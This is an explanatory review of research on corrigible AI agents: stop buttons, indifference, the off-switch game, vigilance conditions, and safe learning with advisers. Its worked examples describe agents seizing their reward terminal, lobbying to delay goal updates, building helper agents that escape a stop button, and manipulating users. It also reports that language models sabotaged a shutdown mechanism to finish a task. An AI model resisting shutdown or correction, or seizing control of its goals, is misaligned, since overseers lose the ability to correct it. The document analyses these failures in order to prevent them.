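Pressing the stop button may not be enough if the agent has built a second agent to help it. The power limit applies to their combined expected power, so it may stop the first agent before the second is finished. But if the limit triggers only once the second agent is running, it stops the first and the second keeps running. The second agent is unlikely to have interlocks of its own, because the first built it to collect more reward and interlocks don't help with that. Holtman described the general problem of stopping such agents as unsolved.

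An agent can also damage an interlock by accident, for instance when it tries random actions to learn. Since some risk always remains, Holtman recommends redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, so that disaster happens only if they all fail at the same time.

### The agent that seizes its input terminal

A stop button can end a bad plan, but people may also want to correct the agent and let it carry on. Holtman therefore adds an input terminal that lets them upload a new reward function. In his example, the owners want the agent to make people happy but can't define happiness, so they begin by rewarding it for the number of people smiling. After the agent exploits an obvious loophole, they upload a version that doesn't count people on drugs that make them smile.

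This arrangement assumes that the agent doesn't take over the terminal, and that the owners notice each loophole and can still fix it. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, warns that people may not survive the discovery of some loopholes.

Suppose the terminal currently holds a function that gives one point per new paperclip. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the step to upload a function that gives 10^10000 points per step whatever happens. Holtman compares an agent that scores each future step with whatever function the terminal will hold at that time, and a redesigned agent that scores every future step with the function it holds now. Over two steps, with c standing for the paperclip score in the second step (at most 10), the two agents expect the following:

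| Action in the first step | Agent that uses future functions | Agent that uses the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 + γc | 10 + γc |
| Upload the huge function | γ × 10^10000 | γc |

The agent that uses future functions seizes the terminal. It would try even if it had only a 1% chance of winning a fight with the people guarding it, because 1% of 10^10000 is still 10^9998. If it lost only the paperclips by failing, overseers could deter it only by keeping its chance of success below about 2 in 10^9999, which no overseer can do.

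For the redesigned agent, uploading the huge function loses it 10 paperclips and gains it nothing, so it makes paperclips. It still accepts corrections, because it builds a new planning world at every step and starts to pursue a new function as soon as people upload it. But it has no incentive to cause or prevent the upload for the sake of its future score, which Holtman calls indifference. Formally, replacing the terminal's future signals with any others leaves the agent's expected total reward unchanged.

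The agent is indifferent to the signal from the terminal but not to the terminal itself, so it might take the terminal apart for scrap metal to make more paperclips. Holtman would put the terminal far from the factory and give the agent an easier supply of metal. He also proposes alarms and penalties to keep the agent away from its paperclip counter and its own computer.

### When the simulated people attack

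In the redesigned agent's planning world, the terminal doesn't work. Simulated people can upload a new function, but the simulated agent keeps pursuing the old one. In simulations reported in the 2020 paper, Holtman explored how this affects a version of the agent that is mathematically different but makes the same choices.

The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first it earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a function that gives −2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. In each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying. Each round of lobbying delays the upload by L steps. An ordinary agent lobbied at every tested value of L above zero, and when L was large enough, it prevented the upload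 altogether. The redesigned agent never lobbied.

Holtman then let the people respond when the factory ignored them. In the planning world, they upload the new function and see that the factory is still making petrol cars. After three steps of this, they conclude that something has broken and attack the factory to disable its petrol-car equipment. The agent can delay the attack by lobbying too.

The real terminal works, so the real people never have a reason to attack. But the agent plans as though they will, and it can postpone the simulated attack by delaying the upload that leads to it. When L was between 0.4 and 0.8, the real agent lobbied to delay the real upload. It didn't lobby at lower values, where lobbying achieves little, or at values of 1 and above. At these higher values, its lobbying is strong enough to hold off the simulated attack after the upload, so it has less need to delay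 the upload itself.

Holtman found it encouraging that the problem disappeared as the agent became more powerful. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent whose power grows gradually could spend time in the middle range, where the problem occurs. The simulation also covers only one small world, with a single way to influence people.

If programmers can read and edit the planning world, they can also change the people in it. Holtman considers giving the simulated people powerful weapons or allies that the real people lack, which would make the agent less willing to start a fight. But he warns that this may make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous. In the car factory, for example, the more damage the simulated people can do when they find their terminal broken, the more the agent gains by stopping them first. For this agent, he thinks it is easier to remove some of the people's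 real weapons from the planning world, so that it can't plan around them. He regards a stop button on the terminal as one of these invisible weapons. Overseers who look strong in the agent's plans may therefore deter it from racing to the button, but may also give it more reason to manipulate them.

Because the agent is indifferent to having its goals changed, its overseers must also plan for goals they may later give it. Holtman calls this indifference "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to a government office that keeps granting subsidies under an old policy until a new one takes effect, even if everyone there knows that the old policy has failed. In one simulation, the equipment for electric cars breaks at step 10 unless the agent pauses production for maintenance at step 3. The agent plans to make petrol cars forever, so it skips the maintenance. After step 6, people upload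 a new function and the agent switches to electric cars, but a few steps later the equipment breaks and production ends. A penalty for skipping maintenance fixed this, but the overseers have to think of the penalty before they know they will want electric cars.

### Vigilance, obedience and caution

Holtman's designs reduce the agent's reasons to interfere with the people at the button, but they don't tell those people when to press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include that decision in their definitions. In their model, an agent makes a first decision, D₁. A human then gives an instruction, H, and the agent makes a second decision, D₂. The variable S records whether the agent and any helpers it has built have shut down, and U is the value of the outcome to the human:

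D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

H = 0 is an instruction to shut down, and S = 0 means the system has shut down. One example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. At D₁ it can steer the conversation so that the user won't want to leave, and at D₂ it can open a new chat window after the user has told it to stop.

A policy is beneficial if E[U] is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

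- The agent is obedient if it always shuts down when told to: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even when something other than the human's usual reasons produces the instruction.
- The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever it is the better option, given what they can see. If E[U | what the human sees] is less than E[U_{S=0} | what the human sees], then H = 0. U_{S=0} is the value of the outcome if the agent shuts down.
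- The agent is cautious if shutting it down does no harm on average: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

They call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures, with probability 1, that the human is vigilant. Every shutdown instructable agent is beneficial. The proof divides the situations the human may face into two groups. Where shutdown is better than continuing, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. In every other situation, continuing is by definition at least as good as shutdown. So E[U] is at least E[U_{S=0}], and caution guarantees that E[U_{S=0}] is at least zero.

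Without caution, an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has taken over a hospital's power supply, so that the human loses 50 by switching the agent off and 40 by leaving it on. A vigilant human is right to leave it on, and an obedient agent will comply, but the human still loses 40.

How vigilant the human has to be in practice depends on how bad the harm can get. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's conversations are worth 1 to the user and 10% cost the user 20, and an obedient chatbot can be shut down at no cost. If the user stops a fraction v of the harmful conversations before the harm occurs, the average value is

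0.9 − 0.1 × 20 × (1 − v) = 0.9 − 2(1 − v)

This is at least zero if v is 55% or more. If a harmful conversation does 1,000 units of harm, v has to be at least 99.1%. Carey and Everitt set no upper limit on the harm, so their guarantee requires vigilance every time.

A human can be vigilant without seeing everything. A user who can't tell which conversations are harmful should judge by the average. With harms of 20, the average conversation is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so a vigilant user shuts the chatbot down every time. With harms of 5, the average is 0.4, so a vigilant user can leave it on, even though one conversation in ten does harm. Better information would let the user keep the good conversations and stop the bad ones. However good the information is, a vigilant human has to draw the right conclusion from it, including about what the agent will do next. A human who always requests shutdown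 is also vigilant, but gets no use out of the agent.

Indifference alone doesn't guarantee that an agent meets these definitions. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, one indifference method produces a shutdown instructable agent and another produces an agent that meets a weaker version of the definition. Both proofs assume that the indifferent agent's behaviour leaves the human vigilant. An agent with no reason to influence the instruction has no reason to deceive the human about it, but also none to warn the human of a danger. One of the methods, causal indifference, does better with helpers. The agent prepares for instructions both to shut down and to continue, while ignoring its own influence on which it will receive, so it avoids building helpers that it couldn't shut down.

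An alternative is to rely less on the human. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have to request it, whether or not anyone does. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee benefit. This approach suits situations where nobody can supervise the agent constantly, but the agent has to know what is good for people, as it tries to learn in the off-switch game. A chatbot could even count as shutdown aligned by manipulating its user into giving the wrong instruction, working out what the user really values, and then doing the opposite of what the user said. If the user came to value being obeyed, that chatbot would do harm. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance would still do at least as well as shutdown after any change in the user's values and behaviour, provided the user remained vigilant.

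Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that always produces a shutdown instructable agent if one exists. It maximises the agent's reward among the policies that satisfy all three conditions. However, checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true values, U, and they point out that anyone who had U could simply build an agent to maximise it. Taken literally, the overseer assumption is therefore circular, so designers would have to approximate the conditions. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, agents trained to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lies by examining an agent's internal workings. They expect some existing methods to fall short because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a very strict requirement.

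## When does an agent gain by letting a human decide?

Holtman's interlocks remove an agent's reasons to interfere with its stop button, but another approach gives it a reason to keep the button working. If an agent is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, the person's decision to press the button is useful information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when this information is worth having in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

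### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U but can't write down the preferences behind it, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the human.

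A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

Without the human, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so its best expected result is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational human will stop it only when U is negative, so its expected result is E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is never worse, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 for every U. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good gains by waiting, because the human will stop it only in the other 1% of cases.

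The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. Suppose the human instead allowed the action with probability q, regardless of U. Waiting would then be worth q × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that already knows U also learns nothing from the human, and it loses by waiting if there is any chance the human will choose wrongly.

### How often may the human be wrong?

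Suppose U is +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in both cases. Waiting gains 10 when the human allows a good action and loses 10 when the human allows a bad one, so it is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

Acting is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is better if e is below 1 − p, which is how often the agent would be wrong if it acted alone. The overseer must therefore err less often than the agent would. With p = 0.6, the limit is 40%, and with p = 0.95 it is 5%. (If p is below 0.5, the agent's alternative is to switch itself off, and the limit is p.)

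An agent may therefore stop deferring to its overseer as it learns. If the human errs 10% of the time, an agent with p = 0.6 expects 5 from waiting and 2 from acting, so it waits. Once p reaches 0.95, it expects 8.5 from waiting and 9 from acting, so it acts. Acting without waiting is then in the human's interest if the agent's probabilities are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

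The limit on the human's error rate also depends on the stakes. If a bad action reduces the human's payoff by 100 instead of 10, an agent with p = 0.95 should wait for any human who errs less than about 34% of the time. But if each question reduces the human's payoff by c, the limit in the original example falls to 1 − p − c/10. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.5, the limit is zero, so the agent has no reason to consult even a perfect human.

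A fixed error rate is a crude model of a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their human allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human allows an action worth −10 about 12% of the time, but one worth −50 less than 0.005% of the time. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the agent's best alternative, is

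Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to U, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is larger when the agent is less certain and the human is more discerning. The second term is the agent's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. This model suits harms that are easy to see, but when harms are hidden, a large one may be no easier to catch than a small one.

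*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models human error more harshly, assuming that an irrational human always picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider this unrealistic. They analyse people who reason as well as their limited abilities allow, and prove that an agent will stay under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than just a single best estimate. They also point out that someone choosing between two options she can't compare may choose differently on different days. An agent that assumes she always has a preference will mistake this for error, which gives it less reason to defer.

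Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to let a human decide but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible.

### When the agent is wrong about itself

The agent compares e with its own estimate of p, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose it believes that p is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, and the human errs 20% of the time. The agent expects 9 from acting and 7.5 from waiting, so it acts. But waiting is actually worth 4 and acting only 2, because the human errs half as often as the agent.

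Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can have this effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, an agent helps a human while learning the human's goals. In Carey's model, the human gives orders and the agent decides whether to follow them. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

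The faulty agent is uncertain and treats the human's orders as evidence, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But in both cases the risky action looks better to it than the safe action or shutdown, so no order can change its decision. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The human can't make up for this, because no other outcome is worth more than 2.

Carey tried several repairs. Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown orders works at first. The human orders the safe action and shuts down any agent that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent can reach the risky action by a route where the human can't shut it down, the faulty agent takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes the working agents shut down too. Giving an agent that is shut down the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly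 lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it, perhaps because the agent can use the button's parts for something else.

The theorem about waiting doesn't cover these cases because it assumes the agent's probabilities are correct. A wrong prior, the beliefs the agent starts with, can do the same damage as a wrong reward function. If the prior gives no probability to U being negative, then p is 1, the limit on human error is zero, and no evidence will change that. Carey concluded that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He recommended a small override module that is simple enough to verify, and an agent with no incentive to remove it.

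An agent can also misunderstand a human who makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping a human to build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape the human wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block either at the side or on top. The usual method of inference treats people as if they were working alone and choosing at random among the moves that suit their goal. A block at the side then counts only two to one in favour of the right shape. If the robot gave that shape a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it

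2b / (1 + b)

If b was below one third, this is below one half, and the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the human does. A robot avoids this problem if it assumes that the human chooses moves to inform it, because it can then infer that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. A stop button is less ambiguous than a block, but it doesn't show the robot what to build.

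Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, in which the human is the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, calls the off-switch result the strongest available reply to this argument. But it conjectures that most real agents will treat their goals as settled rather than uncertain. It acknowledges rival views, such as that training can make deference stable by rewarding it.

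### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

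| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for the human's decision, a human with version 1.0 expects −1 from running the code and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. Suppose instead that the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from the wait that the code is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the highest average the pair can reach without talking, so even a perfectly rational human does better with an agent that bypasses them half the time.

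If the agent could tell the human which kind of code it had, the human could allow only the two good combinations. The average payoff would rise to 2, with the agent waiting every time. They would do equally well if the human told the agent the version and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions.

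Between these extremes, letting the human see more can make the agent wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit does best with an agent that always waits. If the human can see the whole number, under the best plan the agent runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the agent a limited way to send messages can also reduce how often it waits.

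In these examples, an agent that skips the question serves the human if the payoffs include everything the human cares about, but Garber and colleagues warn that they may not. The best plan also requires the human to work out what the agent's question implies. If the human doesn't, extra information can lower the payoff, which could give the agent a reason to keep the human less informed. The off-switch game therefore needs an overseer who judges well and sees, or hears from the agent, whatever the agent sees.

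### Learning when to ask

In the game of Garber and colleagues, which lasts one round, the agent can ask questions without penalty. The Oversight Game penalizes questions and runs over many steps, so the agent and the human can learn when a question is worth the penalty. The human can overrule the agent there only when the agent asks instead of acting on its own.

The main theorem of Overman and Bayati has two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that there is a single function of both players' policies, Φ, such that whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value then has two parts:

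V_agent = Φ + D_agent(the human's policy)

V_human = Φ + D_human(the agent's policy)

A player's own policy doesn't affect that player's D term. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that D_human never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing in any state. This rules out a human who benefits separately from being asked.

Under these conditions, if the agent doesn't lose by switching from "ask" to "play" in a state, the human doesn't lose either. The switch can't affect D_agent, so if the agent gains 2, for example, Φ must have risen by 2. D_human hasn't fallen, so the human gains at least 2. Without the ask-burden assumption, a human who earned 3 from each question, separately from Φ, could lose that 3 while gaining 2 from Φ, and so lose 1 overall.

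The first condition already provides much of the alignment, because whenever the agent gains by changing its own policy, Φ, which the human shares, also rises. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards. The agent's value and the human's value are then the same number, so the theorem follows immediately, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge.

The experiments gave both players identical rewards. In the gridworld, each player loses 50 if the agent enters lava, 0.1 if the agent asks, 0.1 if the human oversees, and 0.05 for every step. Each player therefore loses 0.2 when the agent asks and the human oversees, which is worthwhile (ignoring detours) whenever it prevents a lava accident that has more than a 0.4% chance of happening. The agent's original policy, trained before there was any lava, runs through three patches of it. After 2,500 rounds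 of training, the accident rate had fallen from about 15% to zero. Both players had also learned to intervene less, in about 28% of cases instead of half.

This is good evidence that the two can learn to coordinate, which isn't trivial when they choose at the same time. But the agent's incentive to avoid lava came from the penalty of 50, and someone had to specify which actions were unsafe. The accidents early in training were harmless because the lava was simulated.

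A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the assistant asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. Another language model played the human, and oversight always made a risky step safe, so the experiment assumed a competent overseer rather than testing one.

Overman and Bayati also consider players whose rewards are not quite identical. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can cost the human at most

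4κ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this is 40, which is most of a lava penalty. A disagreement no bigger than the penalty for asking one question can therefore use up most of the guarantee if it persists over many steps.

### Putting deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of the agent's goal, so that it no longer depends on the agent's uncertainty. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order:

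1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible side effects.
5. Task reward, which lies between −B and B.

The theorem for a single round requires large enough gaps between the weights. The most important condition is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

Waiting earns the agent 2α₁ more than acting. The condition makes this larger than the most it could gain by acting, which would come from raising its scores for truthfulness, side effects and task reward from the worst possible to the best. With B = 10, for example, the weights could be 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting then earns 86 more, while the other three scores can add at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85. Waiting is therefore always the best policy, whatever the agent and the human each know.

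This fixes one of Carey's problems, because a sign error in the task reward can no longer outweigh deference. A sign error in the deference utility would still be disastrous, but that utility is much simpler to check. The drawback is that Nayebi's agent waits even for the toddler. In the earlier example with p = 0.95, a human who errs half the time gets 4.5 if the agent waits and 9 if it acts. The agent also asks for approval of every action, however trivial.

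Nayebi proves that an agent can meet his conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. Like Carey and Everitt, he guarantees a benefit by assuming that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. In the example, vigilance means that e is zero. In the off-switch game, the agent decides whether the human is competent enough to consult, whereas Nayebi assumes in his design that the human is.

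Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds, and to agents that create other agents with the same utilities. This version is much weaker. It requires each safety margin, meaning the amount by which a more important utility outweighs the less important ones, to be larger than

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. The margin for side effects is always less than α₄, and M is more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent hardly cares about anything beyond the next step or two. The theorem then limits the chance of a violation over T rounds to a multiple of the errors in the agent's learned utilities and planning. That multiple includes the factor

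(γ^−T − 1) / (γ^−1 − 1)

With γ = 0.1, this factor is about 1.1 billion after ten rounds, so the bound is useless unless the errors are minute.

He also considers hackers who replace the agent's utilities. No program can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

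Benavoli and colleagues also conclude that an instruction to shut down should rank strictly above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. Nayebi gets the same effect with ordinary weights, but only because his task reward is capped. As evidence that current methods don't produce such a ranking, Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's requests.

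## How does an adviser make it possible to learn without fatal mistakes?

In the off-switch game, an agent consults a human because it is unsure what the human wants. An agent may also be unsure how the world works. Agents usually learn this by trial and error, which is dangerous if a single mistake can be permanent. An adviser who already knows what to avoid can help the agent learn more safely.

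### Why trial and error fails

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it collected and the reward the best available policy would have collected. They usually aim for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For example, if each mistake adds 1 to the regret and the number of mistakes is √T, the average regret is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million.

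This only works if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if entering it makes regret grow in proportion to T. Her example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem with rewards of 1 and 0 per step, in which every agent has at least a 50% chance of ruin in one of the two worlds. An agent that chooses wrongly at the first step has an average regret close to 1 however long it runs, and it cannot use what it has learned.

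Repeated choices make survival much less likely. If an agent faces ten independent choices of this kind, its chance of surviving is at most 1 in 1,024 in at least one possible world. Many standard algorithms also sometimes act at random to explore, and Kosoy points out that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. If an agent picks randomly between a safe and a fatal action in 1% of its steps, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 0.7%.

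Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. Others measure regret only from the agent's current state onwards. Plaut and colleagues observe that, by this standard, an agent stuck in a terrible state where every action is equally bad is performing perfectly. Designers could also tell the agent in advance which actions are fatal, but Kosoy notes that human knowledge is often partly intuitive and hard to write down. She would rather let the agent learn this knowledge from a person.

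In the two-world example, one truthful answer is enough for the agent to survive. If the adviser is right with probability 1 − e, an agent that follows the advice survives with that probability in both worlds, so any adviser who does better than a coin flip is useful. If advisers only give advice, the agent can ask several of them and follow the majority. But if an adviser answers by taking the action, one wrong answer is fatal.

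### Kosoy's adviser

In Kosoy's model, advisers answer by acting. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates, in which case the adviser chooses the action and the agent observes the choice and its result. Kosoy calls an adviser "ε-sane" if two conditions hold in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, which means never entering a trap.
- The adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above ε.

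The second condition is mild, because ε can be 1% or less. Kosoy's earlier model required a more skilled adviser, one who chose the optimal action more often than any other, as she explained in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

The agent begins with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The agent then follows three rules:

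1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plans as though that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, it acts. If any of them implies that the adviser never would, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, η.

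Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about action 2. Under the "bonus" hypothesis, action 2 gives a reward of 1 and the adviser takes it 5% of the time. Under the "trap" hypothesis, action 2 is fatal and the adviser never takes it. The agent delegates to the adviser whenever it would otherwise try action 2.

If the bonus is real, the adviser takes action 2 after about 20 delegations on average. This rules out the trap, so the agent can take action 2 from then on. It earns 1 per step, while the adviser, who still prefers action 1, would average 0.525. If the trap is real, the adviser keeps choosing action 1, and the bonus hypothesis becomes less and less likely. With η at 1%, the agent discards it after 90 delegations and settles for action 1.

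Even if the bonus is real, there is a 1% chance that the adviser never takes action 2 in 90 delegations, which leads the agent to discard the true hypothesis. In this example, the agent then loses half its possible reward. In an environment with traps, the same error could lead it into one. A lower η makes the error less likely but requires more delegations.

Kosoy's theorem concerns agents with long planning horizons. If γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less, the horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With suitable choices of η and the interval length, the average regret is at most

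constant × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

and the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold. The agent therefore needs help in a thousandth of the share of steps it needed before.

The constant can be very large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε at 1%, the bound drops below 1, the worst possible regret, only for horizons beyond about 250 million steps. Even this estimate is based on the assumptions that recoverable mistakes cause almost no loss and that a factor the theorem leaves unspecified equals 1. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it guarantees little for an agent with a realistic horizon.

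The two conditions on the adviser also differ greatly in importance, since the adviser can be mediocre at the task but must never enter a trap. If the adviser finds the optimal action a tenth as often, the bound on regret rises by a factor of at most 1.8. But an adviser with a 0.1% chance of entering a trap on each delegation has a 9.5% chance of entering one within 100 delegations. The agent's own safety check also fails with such an adviser, because the agent can no longer infer that an action is safe from the fact that the adviser might take it.

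### A pessimist with a mentor

Kosoy's proof covers a finite number of states and hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds, in which what happens next can depend on everything that came before. The agent also has a list of possible policies for its adviser, whom they call a mentor. The true world and the mentor's true policy must be on these lists.

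The agent is pessimistic. It selects its most probable models of the world, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. Suppose a familiar action is certain to give a reward of 0.6, while a new action gives 1 according to a model with 90% probability and 0 according to another with 6% probability. At β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and tries the new action. At β = 0.95, it must also consider the second, so it chooses the familiar action.

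A pessimistic agent left alone might never try anything new, so the mentor explores instead. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

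Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually falls short of the mentor's by at most an arbitrarily small amount, and that the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But the theorems give no rate, so nobody can calculate from them how long the agent will need its mentor. Cohen and Hutter add that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

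Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example an agent switching off a factory's cooling system. Now imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and pays nothing forever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the twin among its models, expects nothing from any plan that causes E, and either picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

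(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the twin. If w is one in a million, keeping this risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Such an agent takes very unlikely disasters seriously, and it may need its mentor for almost anything new. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. This would make the true model more probable, and its twin along with it.

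The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as a simple enough program could detect it. The mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger either. Cohen and Hutter remark that a person watching an agent may not notice that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if that person, acting alone, would never take those actions by accident. Their assumption is therefore about what the mentor does, which is easier to meet than an assumption about what the mentor can spot. However, the agent also avoids beneficial new events unless the mentor causes them first, and the calculations are intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

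### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that has no list of weighted hypotheses about the world. The reward for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. It never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking what the adviser would do.

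They first prove that an adviser isn't enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the adviser is perfectly safe. Suppose an agent faces a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1, and must choose between two actions in each. The range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one action is completely safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others.

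If the agent asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. No single mistake is very dangerous, but the agent takes the risky action about 450,000 times, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the adviser's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume "local generalization", meaning that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Reusing the advice adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed L. For example, if L is 0.1 per millimetre, a doctor who treats a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3 mm spot adds at most one percentage point of risk.

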